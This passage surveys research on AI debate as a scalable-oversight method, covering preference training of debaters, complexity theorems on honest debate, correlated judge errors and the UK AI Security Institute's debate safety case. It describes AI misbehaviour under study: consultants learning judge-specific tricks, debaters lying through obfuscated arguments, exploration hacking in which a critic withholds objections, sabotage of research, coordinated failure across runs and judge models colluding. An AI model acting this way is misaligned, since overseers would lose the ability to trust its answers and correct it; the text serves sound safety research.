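4. A closing speech scores the judge's confidence in its own debate. An opening speech scores the average of the two debates that grew out of it.

Each branched debate yields three pairs of speeches, one from the openings and two from the closings. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer at the same point in the debate, so any difference in score comes from how well the model argued. The model argued both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs in each of the two rounds of training.

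Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it was, so they turned the two scores *r*₀ and *r*₁ into a target probability that the first speech is preferable:

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

They set γ to 7 for debate. If the judge's confidence is 0.80 after one speech and 0.60 after the other, the target is σ(7 × 0.20), or about 80%. If the judge's confidence is 0.80 and 0.79, the target is about 52%, and training on that pair changes the model little.

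Training then adjusts the model π until its own implied preference matches *P*:

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y*₀ and *y*₁ are the two speeches, π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes speech *y*, and π_ref is the starting model. The constant β, set to 0.5, limits how far the model moves from π_ref. In the first example, the bracketed term has to reach 2.8, so the odds of writing the better speech instead of the worse one must grow by a factor of about 16. In the second example, the factor is about 1.15. A small additional term in the training objective encouraged the model to write the better speech.

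### What the training changed

The fully trained debater beat the starting model in 82.5% of their debates. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated itself than when the starting model did (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues presented this as the first demonstration that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan's debaters had also learned to win, but their training did not clearly help the judge.

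Training consultants with the same procedure raised the share of cases in which the judge believed them from 36% to about half, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model, while the trained consultant appeared to quote less, though that trend was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first. The researchers then tested the models with a different judge, an unmodified GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (the two sets of win rates had a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against, a small-scale form of judge hacking.

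Arnesen and colleagues tried to find out which part of debate helped the judge. They had the trained consultants argue in two further formats. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately and the software combines the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but they never see each other's speeches. Average accuracy over all the stages of training was as follows:

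| Format | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides and comparing them directly accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. The other two points cover all remaining differences, including the debaters' replies to each other. Judges did equally well after debates with only one speech per side. The 2018 proposal had relied on debaters refuting each other, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts.

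The single-speech debates also isolated the effect of training. With one speech each, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, so any difference in the judge's accuracy must come from how the models learned to argue. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start, but in the second half of training it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant. An opponent may therefore be useful during training even if the judge learns little from the replies, because an unsupported claim is less likely to be rewarded when the judge also sees a well-supported one.

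### The debater's own answers

Radhakrishnan's study and that of Arnesen and colleagues both measured how persuasive the trained model was and how accurate the judge became. Neither reported whether training made the model better at choosing the right answer. The rewards did not encourage this either, because the model had to argue for both answers to every question and was rewarded for making a better case for whichever one it was assigned. Training might have improved its reading, and therefore its answers, but only as a by-product.

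Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where a model defended the answer it would have given on its own. They reused their existing debates, picking out the side whose assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro chose when asked directly. Gemini's direct answer was right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden article, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on the image questions.

When a consultant argued for its own choice, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so it could learn nothing from their verdicts. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges still scored higher in open consultancy than in open debate, because the consultant's choice was usually right. With an opponent present, judges accepted right answers somewhat less often and wrong answers much less often, so arguing for a right answer succeeded more often than arguing for a wrong one. Kenton and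 colleagues said the most immediate next step was to train the debaters with the judge's verdicts, and hoped this would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task. Google DeepMind published training experiments of this kind in 2026.

Arnesen and colleagues asked their debater to choose an answer only before preference training, to sort questions by difficulty. It chose correctly 66% of the time. In the debates, the judge was right on 82.5% of the questions the model had answered correctly and on 65.7% of those it had answered wrongly. If the model had defended its own choices, the judge would therefore have accepted roughly 82% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, a wide enough gap for a debater to learn from. But the model had not yet been rewarded for its choices, and a debater rewarded for them could learn to pick the wrong answers this judge tends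 to accept.

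## Theorems about trained debaters, 2023–2026

In the 2018 complexity argument, both debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption matters because an honest debater with limited power may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, studied how the problem affects training. Rewarding a model for winning can teach it to be honest only if it has enough computing power to win honestly. They therefore tried to design debates that an honest player with limited computing power can win, and counted the human judgements these debates would require.

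### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The debaters argue about the result of a long computation of *T* steps, some of which consult the oracle. A model that drafts a contract, for example, might need a human opinion on every clause. The classic theorems about checking the work of one powerful, untrusted computer don't hold when the computation depends on a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras solved this problem by making two debaters compete.

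They called the debate doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. The liar may have unlimited computing power. The simplest version works like this:

1. Alice carries out the computation and writes down every step.
2. Bob repeats the computation and either accepts the result or points to a step he says is wrong.
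3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement.

Bob can find any mistake Alice made by doing the work himself, and if she made none, he has none to point out. The number of human judgements does not depend on *T*.

People often disagree, so a second version lets the oracle's answers vary. At each step that needs a judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then jointly generate a random number that determines which answer the rest of the debate uses, so neither can choose it. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people that one question.

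The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects. Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version depends on *K*, a measure of how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in human opinion. If shifting every judgement by one percentage point can move the final probability by at most two points, *K* is 2. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with *T*, though it can still be large. With *K* = 1, the judge in the published protocol estimates the raters' probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples by the protocol's formula. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants low in proofs like this, so the figure is not a forecast of how many samples would be needed in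 practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that the number would be manageable.

The theorems cover only problems where a person with enough time could check the whole written argument. This is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano described with the class MA. The 2023 result keeps that limit and reduces the human work within it. Obfuscated arguments do no harm because Alice has to spell out every step in a form that Bob can check. In 2018, by contrast, debate was attractive because the players could settle a huge argument by exploring a single path through it.

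The proofs also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately on any question. In the training process that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe, the models use their own knowledge to predict what people would say during self-play, and only the judge's questions go to actual people. After training, the debate still runs but without people, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. Google DeepMind's later practice was instead to deploy only the proposer's first response.

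It is still unclear how necessary the opponent is. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle. It extends the older theory to a setting where the 2023 paper relied on competition between debaters.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out everything is a heavy burden for Alice. A model that submits a large software change would have to document why every line works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to recursive debate, in which the players split a claim into smaller ones and follow only one of them.

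In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose which of Alice's subclaims to attack, and an obfuscated argument left him guessing. In the new protocol, Bob only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
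2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The software works out what these imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the opposite direction, she loses.
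5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for it.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the last one, and Alice gains or loses by comparison with Bob's probability for it.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She also receives a small opening reward that depends on how far Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

The protocol works only if honest arguments are stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

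### A small worked case

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works because of four findings, any three of which would be enough. The claim and all four findings are true. At least two findings would have to be false to overturn the claim. If each has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that two or more are false is highest, at 20%, when the errors always come in pairs, so ρ is 2.

With one level of splitting, the opening reward is worth up to 1/4, the consistency check in step 4 up to 1/2, and the human check up to 1. The table shows Alice's expected reward for three ways Bob might play:

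| Bob's play | Opening | Consistency check | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim and every finding 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then every finding 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gives the claim 20%, then every finding 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself. His new figures imply that the claim is certain, so Alice earns half the difference between 100% and 20%. In the third row, he stays consistent by saying there is an 80% chance that two of the findings are false, but that he cannot tell which. This lowers his probability for each finding to 60%. A person then confirms the finding Alice picks, and she earns the remaining 40%. Bob loses 0.20 more than if he had been honest.

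Now suppose Alice lies, using an obfuscated argument of ten steps that must all be true. One step is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each step 90%, which is consistent because he says exactly one step is false. Alice picks a step and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the step is true and she gains 0.10; otherwise she loses 0.90. On average she gains nothing. In the game Barnes and Christiano described, she would have won nine times out of ten.

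Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument that is not stable. Suppose all ten steps are true, but the rewards are still set for ρ = 2. Bob again gives the claim 0% and each step 90%. Alice now gains 0.10 for certain at the human check and nothing before it. She would get 0.25 from an honest Bob, so Bob benefits from disbelieving a sound argument. Setting ρ to 10 would fix this, because a ten-step chain is stable at that value, but Alice's reward against an honest Bob would fall to 0.01.

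### What the theorem guarantees

In general, if debates have *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

however Bob plays, provided that her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim. If Alice is not always honest, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

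where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. This second guarantee needs no stability. The protocol may therefore reject a sound argument, but with a well-trained Bob it does not reward an unsound one, at least on average over many questions.

The reward for honesty shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With five levels of splitting, it is 1/64 if ρ is 2 and 1/4,096 if ρ is 4. The number of debates needed before the training signal becomes noticeable grows about as fast as the reward shrinks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with ordinary recursive debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random. There, the number grows as *q*ᵈ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. Their protocol needs far fewer debates only when ρ is well below *q*, meaning that the conclusion rests on overlapping evidence.

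Bob's workload also limits how many subclaims Alice can split a claim into at each level. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so practical versions would have to split claims into a few parts at a time.

In an earlier preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the theorem's main proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors on the July 2026 revision. The corrected definition limits the probability that each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong.

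Whether the arguments people care about are stable is an open question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science or law. Mathematical proofs are the clearest counterexample, since one false step can ruin them. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. Real evidence is seldom fully independent. The stability condition allows for this by assuming that errors occur together in the worst possible way, but a protocol still needs a way to judge how strongly several related findings support a conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists debate among the methods that may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

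The result also requires the two players to have similar knowledge. In comments on his posts, Irving explained that Alice and Bob share a set of heuristics, which in practice means they are the same model or similar ones. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, he would expect her to find arguments that Bob could not defend against. He also thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their failure to find any is weak evidence of how often a trained debater would produce them.

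*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same framework and presents a protocol it describes as instance-optimal. The term usually means that a method does about as well as possible on each question, not only on the hardest ones.

### How much the judge has to read

The 2023 theorems are about the number of questions that go to people. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) instead count the bits of the debate and the original input that the judge has to read. They call the smallest sufficient number a problem's debate query complexity.

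The method is again cross-examination. Suppose the judge's full check of a debate can be written as a circuit of about a million simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. The judge then needs to know only what the gate is supposed to do.

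The main theorem applies this to everything debate can decide in the 2018 model:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

Here *n* is the length of the input, and "/poly" means that the judge may also use a fixed set of notes that depends only on *n*. For any problem that debate can decide, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A judge who reads bits at random cannot do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of the input, even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

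According to the paper, an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is a little too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on the whole input. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and a circuit of *n*³ gates would bring it to about 63, which is still very small. But reading a bit takes much less work than making a human judgement. A person deciding whether a step in a legal argument is sound has to understand the step, and perhaps the pages before it.

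The result also returns to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. Alice may have to write an enormous transcript, and Bob has to find the one false entry, which obfuscated arguments prevent him from doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, human value judgements and tests with real language models among their open problems. The theorem removes one possible objection to debate, that the judge would have too much to read, but it does not make the debaters' task easier.

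### Errors that judges share

Asking more people helps with random mistakes, but not with mistakes that most people make. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a debate rule to handle these shared mistakes. The rule assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones.

Under the rule, Bob may overrule the human answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if any such set of answers were wrong.

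Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob overrules it and wins. If 30 answers support her and she needs a majority of them, he can reverse only ten, and she wins by 20 to 10. As in prover-estimator debate, the rule favours arguments that still hold without some of their evidence.

Deciding what counts as all questions is difficult. People might be right 99% of the time on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions from the other 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters reach, but then they have to assume that people answer those well.

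Bob also needs a way to commit to his set of questions, which may be far too large to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff, separately for each question, whether to overrule the answer. Cliff would have to foresee a great deal, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replied that large teams of experts with plenty of time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful results, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this would set ε based on competitiveness rather than safety. The comments also contain a more basic objection, that the answers relevant to any one question may be such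 a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob could overrule every one of them and no argument would survive.

Another way to deal with unreliable judges is to use several and take a majority vote, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

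Language models are much closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of model judges outside debate, measured how strongly errors were correlated within juries made up of a single model. On one benchmark the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for one family of models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for another. Juries that mixed families also did worse than independent errors would predict. If *n* judges have error correlation *c*, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

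$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

independent judges. Eight verdicts with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth about 1.05 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.7 about 1.4. This matters for debate training, because Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments computed rewards from eight verdicts by the same model. The repetition makes the reward less noisy, but probably does little to correct the judge's consistent mistakes. The correlations come from a different task, though, and may be lower for debates.

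*RoPoLL* (2026) considers juries in which some judges are badly broken. If judges give unbounded scores, one broken judge can shift the average by any amount. The paper replaces the average with a more robust estimate that works as long as fewer than about half of the judges are broken. Yes-or-no verdicts are less vulnerable, since one judge among nine can move their average by at most a ninth. Neither the robust estimate nor yes-or-no voting helps when most of the jury shares a weakness, which a trained debater has an incentive to look for.

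### Learning what the judge will accept

All the debate theorems so far assume that the players already know how to play well against the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this leaves out training, since a player may have a winning strategy but no way of finding it. They also expect future AI systems to surpass people more through what the systems have learned about the world than through computing power, so they think a theory of oversight should be about learning.

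In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer predicts the answer, debates it with a responder, and receives the judge's verdict. The players know that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges, but not which one it is, and they are never told the true answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers the proposer gives before it has learned enough to stop giving them.

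They first show that the usual reward for winning can fail to make the responder try. Some correct answers come with arguments that nobody can refute, so in the worst case the responder loses every debate whatever it does. Always agreeing with the proposer therefore has the same worst-case score as any other strategy. In one small example, the proposer starts with the wrong answer a quarter of the time and stays wrong forever because the responder never objects. The remedy is to judge the responder by its regret, which counts only losses it could have avoided. In the same example, players who minimize their regret give at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

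Lechner and colleagues then describe a case where even this is not enough. There are unlimited ordinary questions, and every possible judge agrees that the answer to each is no. But the proposer can successfully defend "no" only by guessing a hidden argument, which it gets wrong half the time. One special question has an unknown answer, which the judge would reveal in the first debate about it. Players who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake, while opposed players who minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time.

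They conclude that cooperating debaters may be a promising alternative to opposed ones, but the theorem shows only that this objective does not guarantee learning, not that opposition prevents it. In the example, the proposer's worst-case score is so poor on the ordinary questions that guessing at random on the special question does not make it worse. A proposer that remembered the answer would have the same worst-case score and make at most one mistake, even with an opponent.

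The cooperating players also aim to minimize wrong answers. Developers cannot reward this goal directly because training rewards can be based only on verdicts. Models that already shared the goal would need much less supervision. Irving and colleagues had rejected joint rewards in 2018 because the players might collude.

The results on faulty verdicts are harder to dismiss because they apply even to players who cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, the players make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is correct, but at least 150 if an average of 100 verdicts are wrong. For harder sets of possible judges, the number of extra mistakes can grow in proportion to both the number of wrong verdicts and the difficulty of the learning problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label, each wrong label adds about one mistake in the long run. These are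 constructed worst cases, and a real judge's errors may do less harm. Still, the results are a reason to care about judge accuracy during training, even though a poor judge can sometimes train a better proposer.

### From an equilibrium to a trained model

The 2025 paper makes the most direct claim about the outcome of training. It considers Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to the strategy that does best against Bob's best response. If suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at every such equilibrium, including approximate ones.

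With ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but only if each player falls short of its best possible score by no more than 1% of the honest reward. With ρ = 2 and five levels of splitting, the honest reward is about 0.016, so the shortfall can be at most 0.00016. Gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to come this close to the best strategy a network could represent. Stable arguments that Alice fully understands must also exist for 99.98% of the questions.

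The proof also doesn't provide a method for training Bob. It constructs him by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, and each correction requires knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure. They prove that a good enough Bob of limited size exists, but not that training will find him. They suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. That is only safe if Bob is close to his best response, because Alice would also score well against a poorly trained Bob.

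Some theorists have studied the learning process. According to Lechner and colleagues, work by Chen and colleagues and by Buzaglo and colleagues gives efficient methods for playing very large debate games repeatedly so that the players' average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium. But developers would normally deploy the final model, and in a zero-sum game the players' current strategies can keep cycling even as their average strategies converge. These methods also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

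The theorems are more informative about which rules to avoid. If an obfuscated argument is a winning strategy under some set of rules, better training makes a model more likely to find it. Rules under which honesty wins are therefore necessary, though not sufficient, for training to succeed in the long run. Based on its equilibrium, the 2025 paper also recommends that developers give the two players different jobs, ask the critic for explicit probabilities, and update the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns from a strong opponent.

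Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the long computation that the debate stands in for would be safe if someone carried it out in full, even with small changes. The second is whether training for debate produces a model that behaves like that computation or a slightly changed version of it. He adds that shared human biases could make the computation unsafe even before training begins. The second question needs experiments, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) planned its work on debate around both theory about training equilibria and evidence from training runs.

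## The UK AI Security Institute's debate programme, 2025–2026

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025, when the government strengthened its focus on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at UK AISI, starting in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking that he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need an AI company's models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take".

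Soon after he arrived, the institute set up a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The institute later split this team into several because different risks called for different work. Researchers could try to break the defences that AI companies already had, such as safeguards against biological misuse, but no reliable defence existed against the risk that a very capable system might pursue harmful goals of its own.

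In March 2025, UK AISI explained why it was taking up alignment in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It was already studying AI control, which uses monitoring and human auditing to contain a system that may be working against its overseers. But it did not expect control to keep working once systems became too capable for humans to audit, so it thought developers would have to align later systems with human intentions. Debate was one of the methods it wanted to help improve.

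Irving, who co-wrote both the alignment team's agenda and its safety case, probably influenced the choice of debate. UK AISI explained in the agenda for its later grants fund that many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate because its teams and collaborators had focused on those areas.

### Dividing the problem

In April 2025, Pfau (2025) described the new alignment team's plans in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Pfau, a member of the team, argued that testing alone cannot cover every case in advance, and that a full proof that a model will always behave well seems too hard. The team instead planned to look for a proof that honesty is the best strategy in a training game, and then run experiments to check that training had found that strategy.

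The team's agenda followed in May. In it, UK AISI calls this sort of proof an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that a system will meet a stated standard if it has enough training time, good enough human data and a large enough network. UK AISI focused first on training honest systems, for several reasons. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deception. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed action was dangerous, or use it for further alignment research without fear of sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define precisely than most other goals.

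The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, but someone can be honest and wrong. UK AISI listed finding a better definition among its open problems, hoping that a game that required only honesty would need weaker assumptions.

The team used safety cases to divide the work because alignment researchers often cannot tell which problem most needs solving next. They tend to choose problems that are theoretically attractive or easy to test and neglect others. A safety case written in advance, which the team called a sketch, lists every claim the final argument would need and leaves gaps where evidence is missing. A complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist can then work on one gap without mastering the rest. UK AISI thought the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment.

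One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to work but thought many of the smaller problems would be worth solving anyway. A member of the team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate.

### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman model to do AI research. One copy of the model advises staff but cannot run code, and another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send the second copy a question, it runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human work.

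The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To argue that it will not, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model's answers are nearly always correct.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use.
4. The model cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

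### A game that rewards correct answers

The company cannot check a superhuman model's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process called *M*. *M* would write out every possible argument and counter-argument and have a simulated human judge every path through them. It would take far too much computation to run. But if debaters playing well give nearly the same answers as *M*, and *M*'s answers are nearly always true, then the debaters' answers are nearly always true.

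Obfuscated arguments could make the two differ. *M* would eventually reach the false step, but a debate that follows one path can miss it. Buhl and colleagues hoped to solve this with prover-estimator debate, then unpublished. That protocol needs stable arguments, but the sketch leaves the evidence for stability blank. If an argument is unstable, they expect the protocol to return no answer, which would make it less useful but not unsafe.

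*M* might also be wrong. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising without being able to give step-by-step reasons, so *M* would have no good argument to judge. A liar could shift the meaning of a word between parts of an argument, much as one did in OpenAI's iceberg debate, and a judge who saw only one part would not notice. Cross-examination catches this kind of inconsistency but prover-estimator debate does not, and Buhl and colleagues hoped a later protocol could combine the two.

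### Training that explores enough

Buhl and colleagues offer only what they call weak evidence that training can find the best strategies. Computers can efficiently solve similar small games if they can list every situation in a table, but a debate between language models has too many situations to list.

They thought the most likely cause of failure was exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training will not reinforce it. A critic might be able to raise a strong objection but never do so, to keep people from learning of it. When training then levels off, the developers may wrongly conclude that the players are playing as well as they can.

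The company would therefore need evidence that the models are earning close to the most reward they could, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. They preferred this to looking for scheming, which is hard to define. Whether a model could have earned more reward is a clearer question. However, more exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things.

Buhl and colleagues suggested several ways to look for missed rewards. Developers could draw many samples from a model they trust and see how much reward the best ones earn. They could also freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence it was not exploration hacking. But the result could be misleading if the critic was deliberately avoiding a strong objection, because it might keep doing so during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues expected a reliable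 test to need new methods for looking inside the network. They did not know how to obtain a robust guarantee and called this "a major gap" in the sketch.

### Good human judgement

Buhl and colleagues worried only about judges' systematic errors, since random errors should average out during training. Their sketch leaves out questions about values, on which they expected judges to be more biased, but AI researchers also make reasoning errors on other questions.

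A company could test human judges by comparing their judgements with known answers in a subject such as mathematics. This might not show how well they judge questions without known answers, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The company would also use a model to imitate the human judges in most debates. That model could misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. The company might be able to rule this out by showing that the judge model is incapable of such deception, but this becomes harder to show as judge models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

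### Mistakes after deployment

A model that behaves well in training may behave differently in use, because it meets new situations or was only pretending to behave well. The sketch deals with this by never ending the training. The models debate every answer and every action in the datacentre, and the company updates them at regular intervals. The 2018 proposal and Google DeepMind's 2026 practice, by contrast, both allow the debate to stop after training.

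Continued training corrects errors after they happen, so it works only if a few errors do little damage. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, Buhl and colleagues put the total loss at no more than roughly

$$m\,k\,\sqrt{T} + m\,\varepsilon\,T$$

ignoring constant factors. Here *m* is the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the delay before the next update, *T* the number of decisions, and ε the share of answers that are still wrong after successful training. The first term grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second grows in proportion to it. With an error rate of 1%, a million decisions could do as much harm as 10,000 of the worst possible ones, so *m* has to be very small. The sealed datacentre and regular resets are there to keep it small.

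The last claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to sabotage a paper. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 40 bad actions. An average run would contain ten errors, and 40 would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent. But a model could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, and its average error rate would still be 1%. UK AISI's agenda names this kind of strategic failure as the worst case. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to prevent coordination between runs, but they concede that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

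A model could also do harm without making a detectable error. A research question may have many acceptable answers, and Pfau warned that a model could always choose the ones that steer researchers away from a certain idea or help create a later security hole. He and his colleagues hoped to design a method, which they called unexploitable search, that would force a model to choose unpredictably among good answers.

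As an extra check, a specially trained copy of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If five debates were independent, a false paper with a 20% chance of passing each one would pass all five about three times in 10,000, while a sound paper with a 90% chance each time would pass all five only 59% of the time. But the debates would involve the same models, so their mistakes would probably be related and the protection weaker.

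Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that the argument fails wherever a single mistake could be disastrous, which probably includes the most dangerous systems. They hoped that earlier systems, used carefully, could help with the research needed for later ones. They did not consider the argument strong with the techniques available at the time, even for the sealed datacentre.

They also asked for experiments, because most earlier ones had used QuALITY and debates with little depth. Nobody knew whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium, whether unstable arguments are common, or whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice.

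### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Researchers in any discipline could apply for up to £1 million, and the UK government announced that Amazon Web Services would provide up to £5 million of computing credits. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year.

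UK AISI's alignment fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. In February 2026 it chose its first 60 projects and its total grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI did not break the money down by subject, so how much went to debate is unknown. Debate appears in several parts of the fund's research agenda, including those on complexity theory, reinforcement learning and the economics of information. But the agenda covers many other subjects, and none of the three projects UK AISI gave as examples is mainly about debate. The closest is a system from LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The other two apply economic theory to AI systems and try to make training outcomes more predictable.

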